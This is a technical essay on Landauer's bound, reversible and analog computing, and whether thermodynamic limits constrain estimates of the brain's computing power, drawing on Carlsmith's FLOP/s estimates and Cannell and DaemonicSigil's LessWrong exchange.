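# Thermodynamic limits of analog computation and what they rule out for estimates of the brain's computing power

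## The question and the quantities it rests on

Analog computers represent numbers by physical quantities that vary smoothly, such as voltage, current or the brightness of a light beam, and use physical laws to do the arithmetic. Digital computers replaced them for most purposes, but engineers have returned to them for neural networks, which mainly perform many multiplications and additions. Many people also describe the brain as an analog computer. A synapse, the junction at which one nerve cell passes a signal to another, has an adjustable strength, and the receiving cell adds up the graded effects of thousands of synapses. Computing this way requires energy, because erasing information releases heat and a signal needs enough energy to stand out from the random thermal motion of whatever carries it. The power available to an analog machine should therefore limit how much it can compute.

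The question is whether that ceiling is lower than the computing power people attribute to the brain. The human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, and most published estimates of the computing power needed to match it lie between 1e13 and 1e17 operations per second (1e13 is a 1 followed by thirteen zeros). If the minimum energy per operation, multiplied by one of these rates, came to more than 20 watts, then either the estimate would be too high or the brain would have to get its results with fewer physical steps than the estimate counts. If it came to a tiny fraction of 20 watts, the limit would not rule out the estimate, and physics would allow machines far more energy-efficient than the brain. The answer matters to AI forecasters. In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell reasons that if the brain is a million times less efficient than the practical limits allow,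 hardware could improve by about that much after matching the brain, but if the brain is already near those limits, hardware could improve only a little.

### One weighted sum, two machines

A multiply-accumulate, or MAC, multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. For inputs 1, 2 and 3 and weights 4, 2 and 1, three MACs give 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. The computation in neural networks consists largely of MACs.

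A digital chip stores each number as a string of bits and represents each bit by a high or low voltage. To multiply two 8-bit numbers, a standard circuit forms 64 one-bit products with 64 logic gates and sums them with dozens of small adders. Another adder then adds the result to a running total. Together these steps use thousands of transistors. The benefit is that small disturbances die out at the next gate, because each gate accepts any voltage near the high or low level and outputs a clean one.

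The analog version needs three resistors and a wire. The inputs are voltages of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 volts, and the weights are conductances (the inverse of resistances) of 4, 2 and 1 microsiemens. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor equals voltage times conductance, so the three resistors pass 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 microamps. Their far ends connect to a single wire held at zero volts, where the currents add because charge cannot pile up at a junction. The wire carries 1.1 microamps, which represents 11.

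Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, pointed out that a single wire can replace a digital adder. He argued that the most efficient machine mixes analog and digital and spreads the information over many wires, each with a well-chosen level of noise, and he thought the brain probably works this way. Nerve cells do seem to mix the two, since they send all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes, and sum the effects of incoming spikes as a graded voltage.

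Nothing on the single wire removes noise from the signal. If noise pushes the current from 1.10 to 1.11 microamps, the answer becomes 11.1. Suppose the wire can carry anything from 0 to 2.56 microamps and the noise is just small enough for a reader to tell 1.10 from 1.11. Then the wire has 256 distinguishable levels, or 8 bits of precision; in general, b bits means 2 to the power b levels. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is signal power divided by noise power, also measures this precision. Each added bit halves the spacing between levels, so the noise amplitude must halve too. Since power is proportional to the square of amplitude, the SNR must rise fourfold for each added bit, and going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies it by 256.

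Some of the noise is unavoidable, because heat keeps every charge in motion. The natural unit for its energy is kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature. This is about 4.1e-21 joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, and 4.3e-21 joules at the brain's 310 kelvin. A signal must have an energy many times kT to stand out clearly from thermal noise.

Estimates of the brain's computing power usually come in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, so a MAC, which is one multiplication and one addition, counts as two FLOPs. The standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, which are far more precise than anything neuroscientists have found at a synapse. Carlsmith (2020) collected the evidence on the brain's precision in *How Much Computational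 Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. One estimate puts the precision of the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane at 6 to 7 bits. Bartol and colleagues (2015) put the precision of a synapse's strength at 4.7 bits or more, and others argue that some synapses have as few as two distinguishable strengths. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be precise enough.

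### Watts, synapses and spikes

Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, put the brain's power consumption at about 20 watts, and Sarpeshkar put it at 12. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about what the brain does with the power.

That uncertainty starts with the number of synapses. The brain has about 1e11 nerve cells, and most sources estimate an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per cell, which gives 1e14 to 1e15 in all. A more precise count is hard to get because synapses are too small to see without an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

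Firing rates are more uncertain. Some cells can fire more than 100 times a second, and older estimates of brain computing power often assumed an average near that. Recordings from living brains mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and even these may be too high, since electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. One analysis of the cat's primary visual cortex suggested that over 90% of its cells might be nearly silent. Carlsmith gives most weight to an argument from energy. Lennie (2003) estimated how much energy a spike uses and how many spikes the cortex's energy supply could support. His main figures gave an average of 0.16 spikes per cell per second, and choosing every parameter to minimize the energy per spike gave 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

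The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic operations per second, where a synaptic operation is one spike arriving at one synapse. The firing rate is estimated partly from the brain's energy supply, so dividing the brain's power by the number of operations does not combine two independent measurements. Anyone claiming that the brain has enough energy for many more spikes would first have to show where Lennie's energy estimates are wrong.

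### From spikes to FLOP/s

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform the tasks a human brain performs, given the right software. His main answer, 1e13 to 1e17, comes from counting the arithmetic needed to model the brain's signalling.

Carlsmith's low estimate is one FLOP per synaptic operation. A spike either arrives or does not, so the model only adds the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage, with no multiplication. His high estimate is 100. In a 2010 book, Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs to model how a synapse's conductance rises and decays over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith adds a margin for whatever else the simple model leaves out. He thinks a similar allowance would cover learning. The top of the range is therefore 1e15 arriving spikes times a deliberately generous 100 FLOPs each.

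The computation that determines whether a cell fires has to be counted separately. The brain has thousands of times fewer cells than synapses, but a typical simulation updates every cell at every time step, whether or not a spike has come in. Applying a simple threshold function to every cell in the brain every 10 milliseconds takes 1e13 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which model the ion currents through a cell's membrane, take 120 FLOPs per cell for every tenth of a millisecond, or about 1e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith considers these equations more detailed than the tasks require.

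The estimate depends heavily on the counting method. Updating every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, gives 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained a deep network to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and running a network of that size for every neuron would take about 1e21 FLOP/s. But similar counting can greatly overestimate the computing power of a machine we understand. A V100 graphics chip has about 2e10 transistors switching at about 1e9 cycles per second. One FLOP per transistor per cycle would suggest 2e19 FLOP/s, but the chip reaches about 1e14. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower estimates stronger than those for higher ones. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that the task needs more than 1e21 below 10%.

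The highest numbers he gets from a different method come from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, whose function researchers understand better than that of most circuits. In the 1980s the roboticist Moravec compared the retina with his own machine-vision programs and estimated that it performs 1e9 calculations per second. Scaling up to the whole brain by mass, cell count, synapse count or energy use multiplies this by 1e3 to 1e6, which gives 1e12 to 1e15. Recent neural networks that predict the spikes of the retina's output cells need far more computation, about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell for one trained on salamander retinas and 1e8 for another trained on primate retinas. With a million output cells, that gives 1e13 or 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina and 1e16 to 1e20 for the brain.

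Carlsmith rightly treats these retinal figures as weak evidence. The networks are the size their designers happened to choose, and nobody has shown that smaller ones would fail. The salamander network would use about 2e10 FLOP/s on a greyscale patch of 50 by 50 pixels, whereas an efficient image classifier uses about half that to process colour images of 224 by 224 pixels ten times a second. The 1e20 figure also depends on the largest scaling factor, which is based on synapses.

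Estimates are higher still for emulation, which means reproducing the brain's internal processes and not merely matching its performance, as in Carlsmith's estimates. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the figures from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap: 1e18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking cells, 1e22 for the detailed electrical behaviour of cells and 1e25 for their chemistry as well.

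Work from 2025 and 2026 has left the range about where it was. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports a spread of 1e15 to 1e17 in the literature, adopts 1e16 and says there is no canonical answer. It also gives each synapse 4.7 distinguishable states, citing Bartol and colleagues, but their figure was 4.7 bits, or about 26 states. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, still consider it an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs. That question accounts for most of the spread.

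One recent estimate is much higher than the others. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6e16 to 1.7e18 FLOP/s, and 6.2e18 by a second method based on storage capacity. The first result multiplies 1,000 to 10,000 operations per cell by a firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, the maximum allowed by the brief dead time after each spike. No brain fires all its cells at that rate. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same calculation gives 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s, so the paper's estimate gives little reason to raise the range.

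### The energy budget per operation

Dividing 20 watts by a rate of operations gives the energy available for each one. At 310 kelvin, in joules and in multiples of kT:

| Operations per second | Energy per operation | In units of kT |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 2e-12 J | about 5e8 |
| 1e15 | 2e-14 J | about 5e6 |
| 1e17 | 2e-16 J | about 5e4 |

The extreme retina-based figure of 1e20 would leave 2e-19 joules, or about 50 kT.

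These budgets are generous because they assume the brain uses all its energy for computation. Cells also use energy to stay alive, maintain their resting voltage and send spikes down long fibres. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites an estimate that about 95% of neural energy goes to communication. If so, 1 watt remains for arithmetic, which at 1e15 operations per second is 1e-15 joules per operation, or about 2e5 kT.

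It is harder to settle what counts as an operation. Carlsmith estimates how much arithmetic a digital computer would need, and he says explicitly that his figures do not assume the brain performs anything like a FLOP. Chiel and colleagues doubt that anyone can state the brain's efficiency in watts per FLOP before defining a biological equivalent, and they expect the analog character of its computing to make that hard. The 40 FLOPs that Sarpeshkar assigned to a synapse's response describe one conductance rising and dying away, which the synapse does in a single physical process. The thermodynamic minimum energy applies to that process, however many FLOPs a simulation of it would take. A minimum energy per physical event therefore bears directly on the 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic operations. Testing the FLOP/s estimates above that range, as Carlsmith's "limit method" does with the minimum heat of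 erasing a bit, also requires an assumption about how many FLOPs each event corresponds to.

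## What erasing a bit costs, and whether reliability and speed cost more

Any minimum energy per physical event has to come from a law of physics, and the best-known candidate is a limit on erasing information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a machine must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for every bit it erases. At body temperature that is about 3e-21 joules, so 20 watts would allow at most 6.7e21 erasures per second.

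The second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum on the heat released by erasing a bit. A memory that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1 has entropy k ln 2, where entropy measures how many states a system might be in. Resetting the memory to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one possible state and so reduces its entropy to zero. The second law does not let the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q must be at least kT ln 2, whatever the memory's material or design.

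Ordinary logic often erases information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so three input pairs lead to a 0. If all four input pairs are equally likely, they carry 2 bits, and the output carries 0.81 bits on average. A gate that discards its inputs therefore loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 0.82 kT of heat. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information because its output determines its input, so its minimum heat release is zero.

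### Erasing a bit with a bead and a laser

For fifty years nobody tested the bound, because 3e-21 joules of heat is too little to measure directly. Physicists then found they could calculate the heat from the motion of a single particle. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the full account of such an experiment, whose first results appeared in 2012.

Their memory was a silica bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam that jumped 10,000 times a second between two points about a micrometre apart held the bead in one of two energy wells, the left for 0 and the right for 1. At high laser power the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it by chance. To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser until the barrier was 2.2 kT high and moved the cell so that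 the water dragged the bead to the left, whichever well it started in. Then they stopped the cell and raised the barrier again.

A fast camera recorded the bead's path, and the drag force multiplied by the distance the bead moved gave the heat. Slower erasures released less heat. A curve fitted to the results and extended to infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, against a predicted kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT. The bound holds for the average over many runs. Some individual runs released less heat than the bound, and a few even absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules happened to push the bead the right way.

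However, the bead did not always end up on the left. To approximate complete erasure, Bérut and colleagues used the weakest push that worked at least 95% of the time and averaged over only the successful runs. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, did not need this correction. They photographed a 200-nanometre particle every 10 milliseconds, and a computer applied voltages that pushed it as a pair of wells would. With a barrier of 13 kT, erasure was complete and took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. They also ran a control that lowered and raised the same barrier without tilting the wells, so the particle ended in either well at random and no information was lost. That took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control is the more telling result because it ties the heat to the loss of a possible state rather than to anything else in the procedure.

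Later tests used nanomagnets and single atoms. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) also describes an experiment that moved charge through a resistor without erasing anything and released much less heat than kT ln 2.

These figures exclude the energy used by the apparatus. The laser that lit Jun's particle had a power of 5 milliwatts, so it used about 0.075 joules over a 15-second cycle, more than 1e19 times the heat released by the erasure. The experiments therefore confirm the law but don't show that a complete machine could come close to the limit it sets.

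A more practical kind of memory has now come close to the bound. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, stored a bit in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, puts the energy for a flip at about five times the bound at the device's operating temperature of −269 °C, or about 4 kelvin. There, kT is 75 times smaller than at room temperature. But a refrigerator must pump the heat out, and even a perfect one would multiply the energy by 75, bringing the total to about five times the room-temperature bound. Real refrigerators use considerably more energy.

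### Does a reliable bit cost fifty times more?

Cannell thinks Landauer's bound, kT ln 2, is far too low for any useful machine. *Brain Efficiency* gives the probability that heat flips a bit as exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. An electronvolt (eV) is 1.6e-19 joules, or about 39 kT at room temperature, and Landauer's bound is 0.018 eV. A bit held by 0.1 eV fails once or twice in a hundred tries, and one held by 1 eV fails about twice in 1e17. Chips need error rates that low because they switch more than 1e18 times a second. Cannell therefore takes 1 eV, more than 50 times Landauer's bound, as the practical minimum for a reliable bit. At 1 eV per bit operation, 20 watts would power 1.2e20 operations per second, compared with 6.7e21 at Landauer's bound.

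In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the LessWrong contributor DaemonicSigil objected that although a machine needs the 1 eV to hold the bit, no law requires it to turn that energy into heat when it erases the bit. Cannell had cited a paper by Michael Frank, a specialist in computers that recover their energy. According to DaemonicSigil, Frank assumes in only one section that the machine throws its signal energy away, and in the next he explains how to recover it.

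A short calculation settles the point of physics. Start with a memory that can move freely between 0 and 1, and slowly raise the energy of state 1 from zero to E. Raising it takes work only while the memory is in state 1, and the higher the energy of that state, the less time the memory spends there. At height E the probability of finding it there is 1/(1 + exp(E/kT)). Adding up the work over the whole climb gives

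kT [ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−E/kT))].

Raising state 1 gradually takes an average amount of work that approaches kT ln 2 as E grows. Going from 0.5 eV to 1 eV makes the bit far more reliable and takes almost no extra work, because by then the memory is hardly ever in state 1. If state 1 is instead raised in a single jump, the memory is in that state half the time. The jump then lifts it by the full E, which it releases as heat when it drops to state 0. The average loss is about E/2, or 19 kT for a bit of 1 eV.

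The same reasoning covers erasures that sometimes fail. If the memory ends in the wrong state with probability e, it retains entropy kH(e), where H(e) = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e). Less entropy has to leave, so the minimum heat is kT (ln 2 − H(e)). Bérut and colleagues state this general form of the bound. Their slowest erasure, lasting 40 seconds, succeeded only about 80% of the time. The minimum heat for that success rate is 0.19 kT, and the average over all runs was 0.26 kT.

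| Error probability | Energy holding the bit, from Cannell's formula | Minimum heat on erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 kT | 0 |
| 10% | 2.3 kT | 0.37 kT |
| 1% | 4.6 kT | 0.64 kT |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 kT | 0.69 kT |
| 1 in 1e17 | 39 kT (1 eV) | 0.69 kT |

So reliability doesn't raise the minimum heat above kT ln 2. Jun's experiment also supports this, since erasing the bit took 0.71 kT even though the particle sat behind a barrier of 13 kT.

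In the comments under the reply, Cannell maintained that kT ln 2 applies only to an erasure that takes infinite time or has a useless 50% chance of error. He is right about time, but the 50% seems to come from a coincidence. Setting the error probability exp(−E/kT) to one half gives E = kT ln 2, which equals Landauer's bound but describes the energy holding a bit that is wrong half the time. The minimum heat at 50% error is zero, because an operation that leaves the memory equally likely to be 0 or 1 has erased nothing.

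Cannell's other answer is much stronger. He says he meant only conventional irreversible hardware, which does turn all its signal energy into heat, and he includes the brain in that category. Evidence from outside the dispute supports him on chips. Ray and Crutchfield (2022), in *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing*, put today's transistor logic at 1,000 to 10,000 times Landauer's bound and say that it will never work accurately below about 100 times the bound. That minimum is nearly 2 eV, a little above Cannell's. Whole processors are far less efficient than their individual gates, and Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, put modern computers at about a billion times the bound.

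By the end of the exchange the two agreed on most of the physics. DaemonicSigil accepted about 1 eV for machines that throw away their signal energy, and Cannell accepted that he should write "limits for conventional computation" where he had sometimes written just "thermodynamic limits". They still disagreed about which limit matters. Cannell wants to forecast the next generations of hardware, and the conventional limit is the useful one for that. DaemonicSigil worries that people hear "thermodynamic limit" and conclude that nobody could ever do better, when the claim depends on how hard it is to build other kinds of machines.

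DaemonicSigil is right about the words, and for the question of what the brain can compute the distinction has teeth. The lower figure excludes an estimate of the brain's computing power whatever the brain's mechanism. The higher one excludes it only if the brain works like a conventional chip. The gap is wide even for a single operation. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and discarding both erases at most 16 bits, so a digital machine could in principle do it for about 0.3 eV, against Cannell's roughly 6,000 eV for an analog multiplication of the same precision. (A standard multiplier would need more than 0.3 eV even at the bound, because each of its gates discards its own inputs.)

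### Paying for speed

An erasure at the bound takes forever, and the bead shows why. Water resists a moving bead with a force proportional to the bead's speed, and friction releases heat equal to that force times the distance covered. Crossing the same distance in half the time doubles the speed, and with it the force and the heat. For an erasure lasting a time τ, the total is therefore

heat = kT ln 2 + a/τ,

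where a is a constant that depends on the device. In Bérut's experiment it was about 8 kT-seconds. An erasure lasting 10 seconds would thus release about 1.5 kT, and one lasting a millisecond would release about 8,000 kT, if the formula still held at that speed.

Better devices and better procedures can lower a. When friction causes the extra heat, a grows with the square of the distance the particle moves, so moving it 10 nanometres instead of one micrometre reduces a by a factor of 10,000. The timing of the push also matters. *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) calculates that one published procedure, applied to a bead like Bérut's, would release about 2,000 times as much extra heat as the best procedure of the same duration.

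Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing*, applied this to whole computers that must perform N operations within a time limit. A serial computer performs them one after another, so each gets only 1/N of the time. The speed term for each operation therefore grows in proportion to N, and the extra heat for the whole job grows as N squared. A parallel computer adds processors as the job grows, so each operation can take as long as before and the heat per operation stays constant. With a at 2 kT-seconds, roughly the value for optical traps like Bérut's, a serial computer performing a thousand operations in one second would dissipate about 2,000 kT per operation, compared with 2.7 kT for a thousand processors working in parallel.

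Few real jobs can run entirely in parallel. By Konopik and colleagues' formula for mixed jobs, a million operations of which 1% must run in sequence need about 120 times as much extra energy for speed as a fully parallel job. A fully serial machine would need a million times as much as the parallel job, so the mixed job keeps most of the advantage of running in parallel.

Their figure for ordinary electronics is harder to accept. They take the energy that Intel's Xeon Phi processor uses per bit operation, about 1.4e-11 joules, attribute all of it to speed, and get 2.5 kT-seconds for a. The formula then implies that a processor slowed to one operation per second would come within about a factor of ten of Landauer's bound. It would not, because a conventional gate discards its signal energy at any clock rate.

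The brain fits the parallel case well, since its synapses all work at once, each one receives spikes only rarely, and its parts are tiny. For an ion crossing a cell membrane a few nanometres thick, friction sets a at very roughly 1e-8 kT-seconds. Over the millisecond or so that a synaptic signal lasts, the speed term is far below kT, so speed alone does not raise the brain's minimum much above Landauer's bound.

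Not every fast process has to produce this much heat, because the one-over-time rule describes systems that stay close to thermal equilibrium. Ray and Crutchfield simulated a superconducting circuit that swaps 0 and 1 within nanoseconds with less than kT ln 2 of net work. The circuit behaves like a ball released on one side of a bowl, which rolls through the bottom and up the other side, where the controller catches it before friction has taken much of its energy. Most of the work put in at the start is recovered at the end. A swap erases nothing, so the result does not contradict Landauer. It shows that the heat produced by a fast operation depends on how strongly the device is coupled to its surroundings.

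### Getting the signal energy back

In a conventional chip, a 1 is stored as charge on a short wire and the transistors attached to it, which together have a capacitance C. Charging this node from a supply at a fixed voltage V draws an energy of CV². Half is stored on the node and half heats the transistor, however well the transistor conducts. When the bit returns to 0, a transistor connects the node to ground and the stored half also becomes heat. A node of 0.1 femtofarads at 0.7 volts stores about 2.5e-17 joules, or 6,000 kT. Cannell's point about conventional hardware is based on this discharge.

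Adiabatic switching avoids most of the loss by changing the supply voltage gradually, so that the node's voltage stays close to it. Current then flows across only a small voltage difference, and little of the energy turns into heat. If the transistor has resistance R and the ramp lasts a time T much longer than RC, the loss is about CV² multiplied by RC/T, so a ramp ten times as long loses a tenth as much. When the supply voltage ramps down again, the charge flows back into the supply. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) adds that a transistor must never turn on while there is a voltage across it or turn off while current flows through it. Breaking either rule loses energy proportional to CV² in each cycle, and slowing down does not reduce that loss.

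The charge also needs a path back to the supply, which makes the loss of information in Landauer's argument a problem for circuit design too. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software that converts ordinary circuits into energy-recovering ones, explains that a conducting path out of the node exists only if the circuit un-computes the node's value. A gate that has lost its inputs cannot open the right path, so reversible logic keeps them. The machine computes its answer, copies it to a blank register and runs the same steps backwards, which returns the intermediate charges to the supply and leaves the working memory clean. Only the answer ever needs erasing, once it is no longer needed. This requires extra wires for the retained values and extra steps for the backward run.

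Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) blamed this overhead, together with the loss of speed, for the scarcity of adiabatic circuits after more than twenty years of research. The power supply is another difficulty. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic test chips in which the logic returns most of its switching energy. But about as much power still flows into these chips as into conventional ones, and the supply has to take it back, store it and send it out again up to a billion times a second. A supply that lost a fifth of the energy on each round trip would limit the saving to four-fifths, even if the logic lost nothing.

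In August 2025 the London company Vaire Computing, where Frank now works, tested a chip called Ice River that has such a supply on board. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board supply that swings the voltage up and down like a pendulum. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of a trade-press report, says that at 500 megahertz conventional driving would have used 1.77 times as much energy for a plain array of capacitors and 1.41 times as much for an adder. The adder's figure is a 29% saving, which agrees with Science News. Simulations had predicted a factor of two.

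The saving is small beside the factor of 1,000 or more between transistor logic and Landauer's bound, though Vaire designed the chip mainly to test the supply. Hannah Earley, the company's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*) that the logic consisted of simple, unoptimized adders and shift registers, and that the second chip concentrates on logic. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Cannell's 2023 remark that the field was roughly one lone researcher and some students is now out of date. His doubts about practicality have held up better, especially his point that reversible machines take up more space.

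The case for reversible chips rests on the same arithmetic as the parallel computer. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes Earley's calculation of how a reversible chip's heat falls as it slows down. Twice as many chips running at half speed do the same work in the same time with about half the switching loss. AI computations suit this well because they divide easily among many processors. But cutting the loss a thousandfold would take roughly a thousand times as many chips, each a thousand times slower, and transistors leak a little current whenever they have power. Beyond some point, the leakage from all those chips outweighs the savings from slower switching.

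## Whether Landauer's bound applies to analog machines

Landauer's argument is about memory. Bérut's bead could rest in either of two wells for a long time, and erasure left it only one. An analog wire need not store its value this way. In the three-resistor circuit, the wire carries 1.1 microamps only while the input voltages produce that current. When the voltages change, the current changes with them, and no step has to reset the old value.

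Suppose an analog machine's input sets the point c to which a spring pulls an object, and the object's position is the output. Thermal motion makes the position vary around c with a variance of kT/κ, where κ is the spring's stiffness. This variance is the same for every c, so the object's entropy does not depend on the input. The second law requires the object to release heat only when its entropy falls, so it sets no minimum here. If the input moves c slowly enough, the object follows and the heat released approaches zero.

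Some analog circuits still use a lot of energy. The three resistors dissipate 0.21 microwatts as heat while the inputs are on, or about 50,000 kT per nanosecond. But a better design can reduce that heat.

### A gate that follows its inputs

López-Suárez, Neri and Gammaitoni (2015), in *Sub k_BT micro-electromechanical irreversible logic gate*, measured the heat from a device that works like the object on the spring. The device is a springy silicon nitride beam 200 micrometres long, fixed at one end, with two electrodes near its tip. A voltage on either electrode bends the beam, and any bend past a threshold counts as a 1, so the beam acts as an OR gate. An OR gate loses as much information as an AND gate, so it too must release at least 0.82 kT on average if it discards its inputs.

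The experimenters raised and lowered the voltages about 1,000 times for each setting and calculated the work from the beam's movement. When they changed the voltages slowly enough, the heat was well below kT. For two linked beams acting as a NOR gate, a type of gate that can be combined to build any logic circuit, they estimated the heat at 0.31 ± 0.05 kT. They concluded that logical irreversibility sets no minimum heat.

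That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The input voltages stay on the electrodes while the beam's output is read, so the gate has not discarded them. *A discussion about LNG Experiment* (2017) argues similarly, describing the beam as a reversible gate with three inputs and three outputs, which Landauer's principle allows to run below kT ln 2. López-Suárez and colleagues themselves point out that the beam springs back when the voltages are removed, and that storing the result would require a separate memory, whose reset might dissipate kT ln 2.

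Kish (2016), in *Comments on "sub-KBT micro-electromechanical irreversible logic gate"*, objected that the experimenters had left out the energy needed to charge the electrodes. For an error probability ε, he estimates this energy at about kT ln(1/ε), or 70 to 100 kT at the reliability people expect of chips, and an ordinary driving circuit turns all of it into heat. His formula is a rearrangement of Cannell's. The obvious reply, also Cannell's, is that a circuit that changes its voltages gradually can recover the charge. Kish anticipated this and argued that a recovery circuit needs extra switches, each of which would dissipate about as much as it saved at such small energies. Existing energy-recovering chips do not show whether he is right, because their signals are far larger than 100 kT. The beam is therefore good evidence that computing a function need not release kT ln 2, but it is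 poor evidence that a whole working machine could dissipate so little.

### Resetting an analog value

Landauer's bound applies to an analog machine when it stores a value and later clears it, as when one switch disconnects a charged capacitor from its source and another later discharges it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues leave analog computers out of their review of Landauer's principle, but *Landauer Bound for Analog Computing Systems* (Diamantini, Gammaitoni and Trugenberger, 2018) extends the bound to this case.

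If a stored value can lie anywhere in a range, and the smallest distinguishable step divides that range into M parts, resetting the value removes k ln M of entropy and so releases at least kT ln M of heat. With b bits of precision, M is 2 to the power b, so the minimum heat is b kT ln 2. For an 8-bit analog value, this is 5.5 kT, or 2.4e-20 joules at body temperature, the same as the minimum for clearing eight digital bits.

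Diamantini and colleagues derived the result from a model of a magnet in which each atom's magnetic direction can point anywhere. Cooling the magnet lines the directions up, which amounts to resetting a continuous variable. In classical physics the entropy would fall without limit as the alignment became perfect, so a perfect reset would take infinite work. Quantum mechanics prevents this by setting a smallest distinguishable patch of directions. The number of patches is 8πL/ħ, where L is the angular momentum and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a cube of 125 atoms acting together, each contributing about one ħ, that gives about 3,140 states, or 11.6 bits. A magnetic dot 20 nanometres across could hold 27.6 bits, and resetting it would release 19.11 kT. (The paper gives the dot about 200 million atoms, but that is the number of states; by its own formula the dot needs about 8 million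 atoms.)

From this they conclude that nobody can build a computer with infinite precision, and that all computers are therefore digital. Only the first conclusion follows, because a machine of finite precision can still add numbers by merging currents on a wire. In most analog hardware, thermal noise also makes the smallest distinguishable step much larger than the quantum step.

*Bridging the Band Gap* (Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell, 2021) applies the analog bound to a proposed neural network that multiplies with light. A digital multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) on 32-bit numbers takes about 1,000 logic gates, which puts its Landauer minimum near 3e-18 joules. The optical design has a theoretical minimum of 5e-20 joules per MAC, because interference between light beams is reversible and only the detector turns the result into a definite reading. The paper's figure for the analog bound,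 about 6e-25 joules per detector pixel, cannot be right, because resetting a 32-bit value takes at least 32 kT ln 2, or 9e-20 joules at room temperature. Its main point still holds, since one detector reading can give the sum of many products, which spreads the reset energy across them.

### A neural network made of springs

Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference in Deep Neural Networks*, sought the least energy needed to run a trained neural network. Each unit in such a network takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and applies a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the first version he argued that the weighted sums could be computed without using energy but ReLU could not, because a unit switching between active and inactive resembles a bit. He therefore assigned a minimum energy of kT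 ln 2 to every unit that switched on or off. His 2026 revision drops this minimum, because a unit that simply follows its input has no long-lived states to erase.

In the revised scheme, the value of each unit is the position of a physical object, and an elastic force pulls that object towards the value the previous layer calls for. For a network with one hidden layer the energy is

½κ|h − f(W₁u + b₁)|² + ½κ|y − W₂h − b₂|²,

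where u is the input, h the hidden layer, y the output, f the ReLU function, W₁ and W₂ the weights, and b₁ and b₂ constant offsets. The energy is zero only when h and y have the values that an ordinary computer would calculate. To run the network, one imposes an input and lets everything settle.

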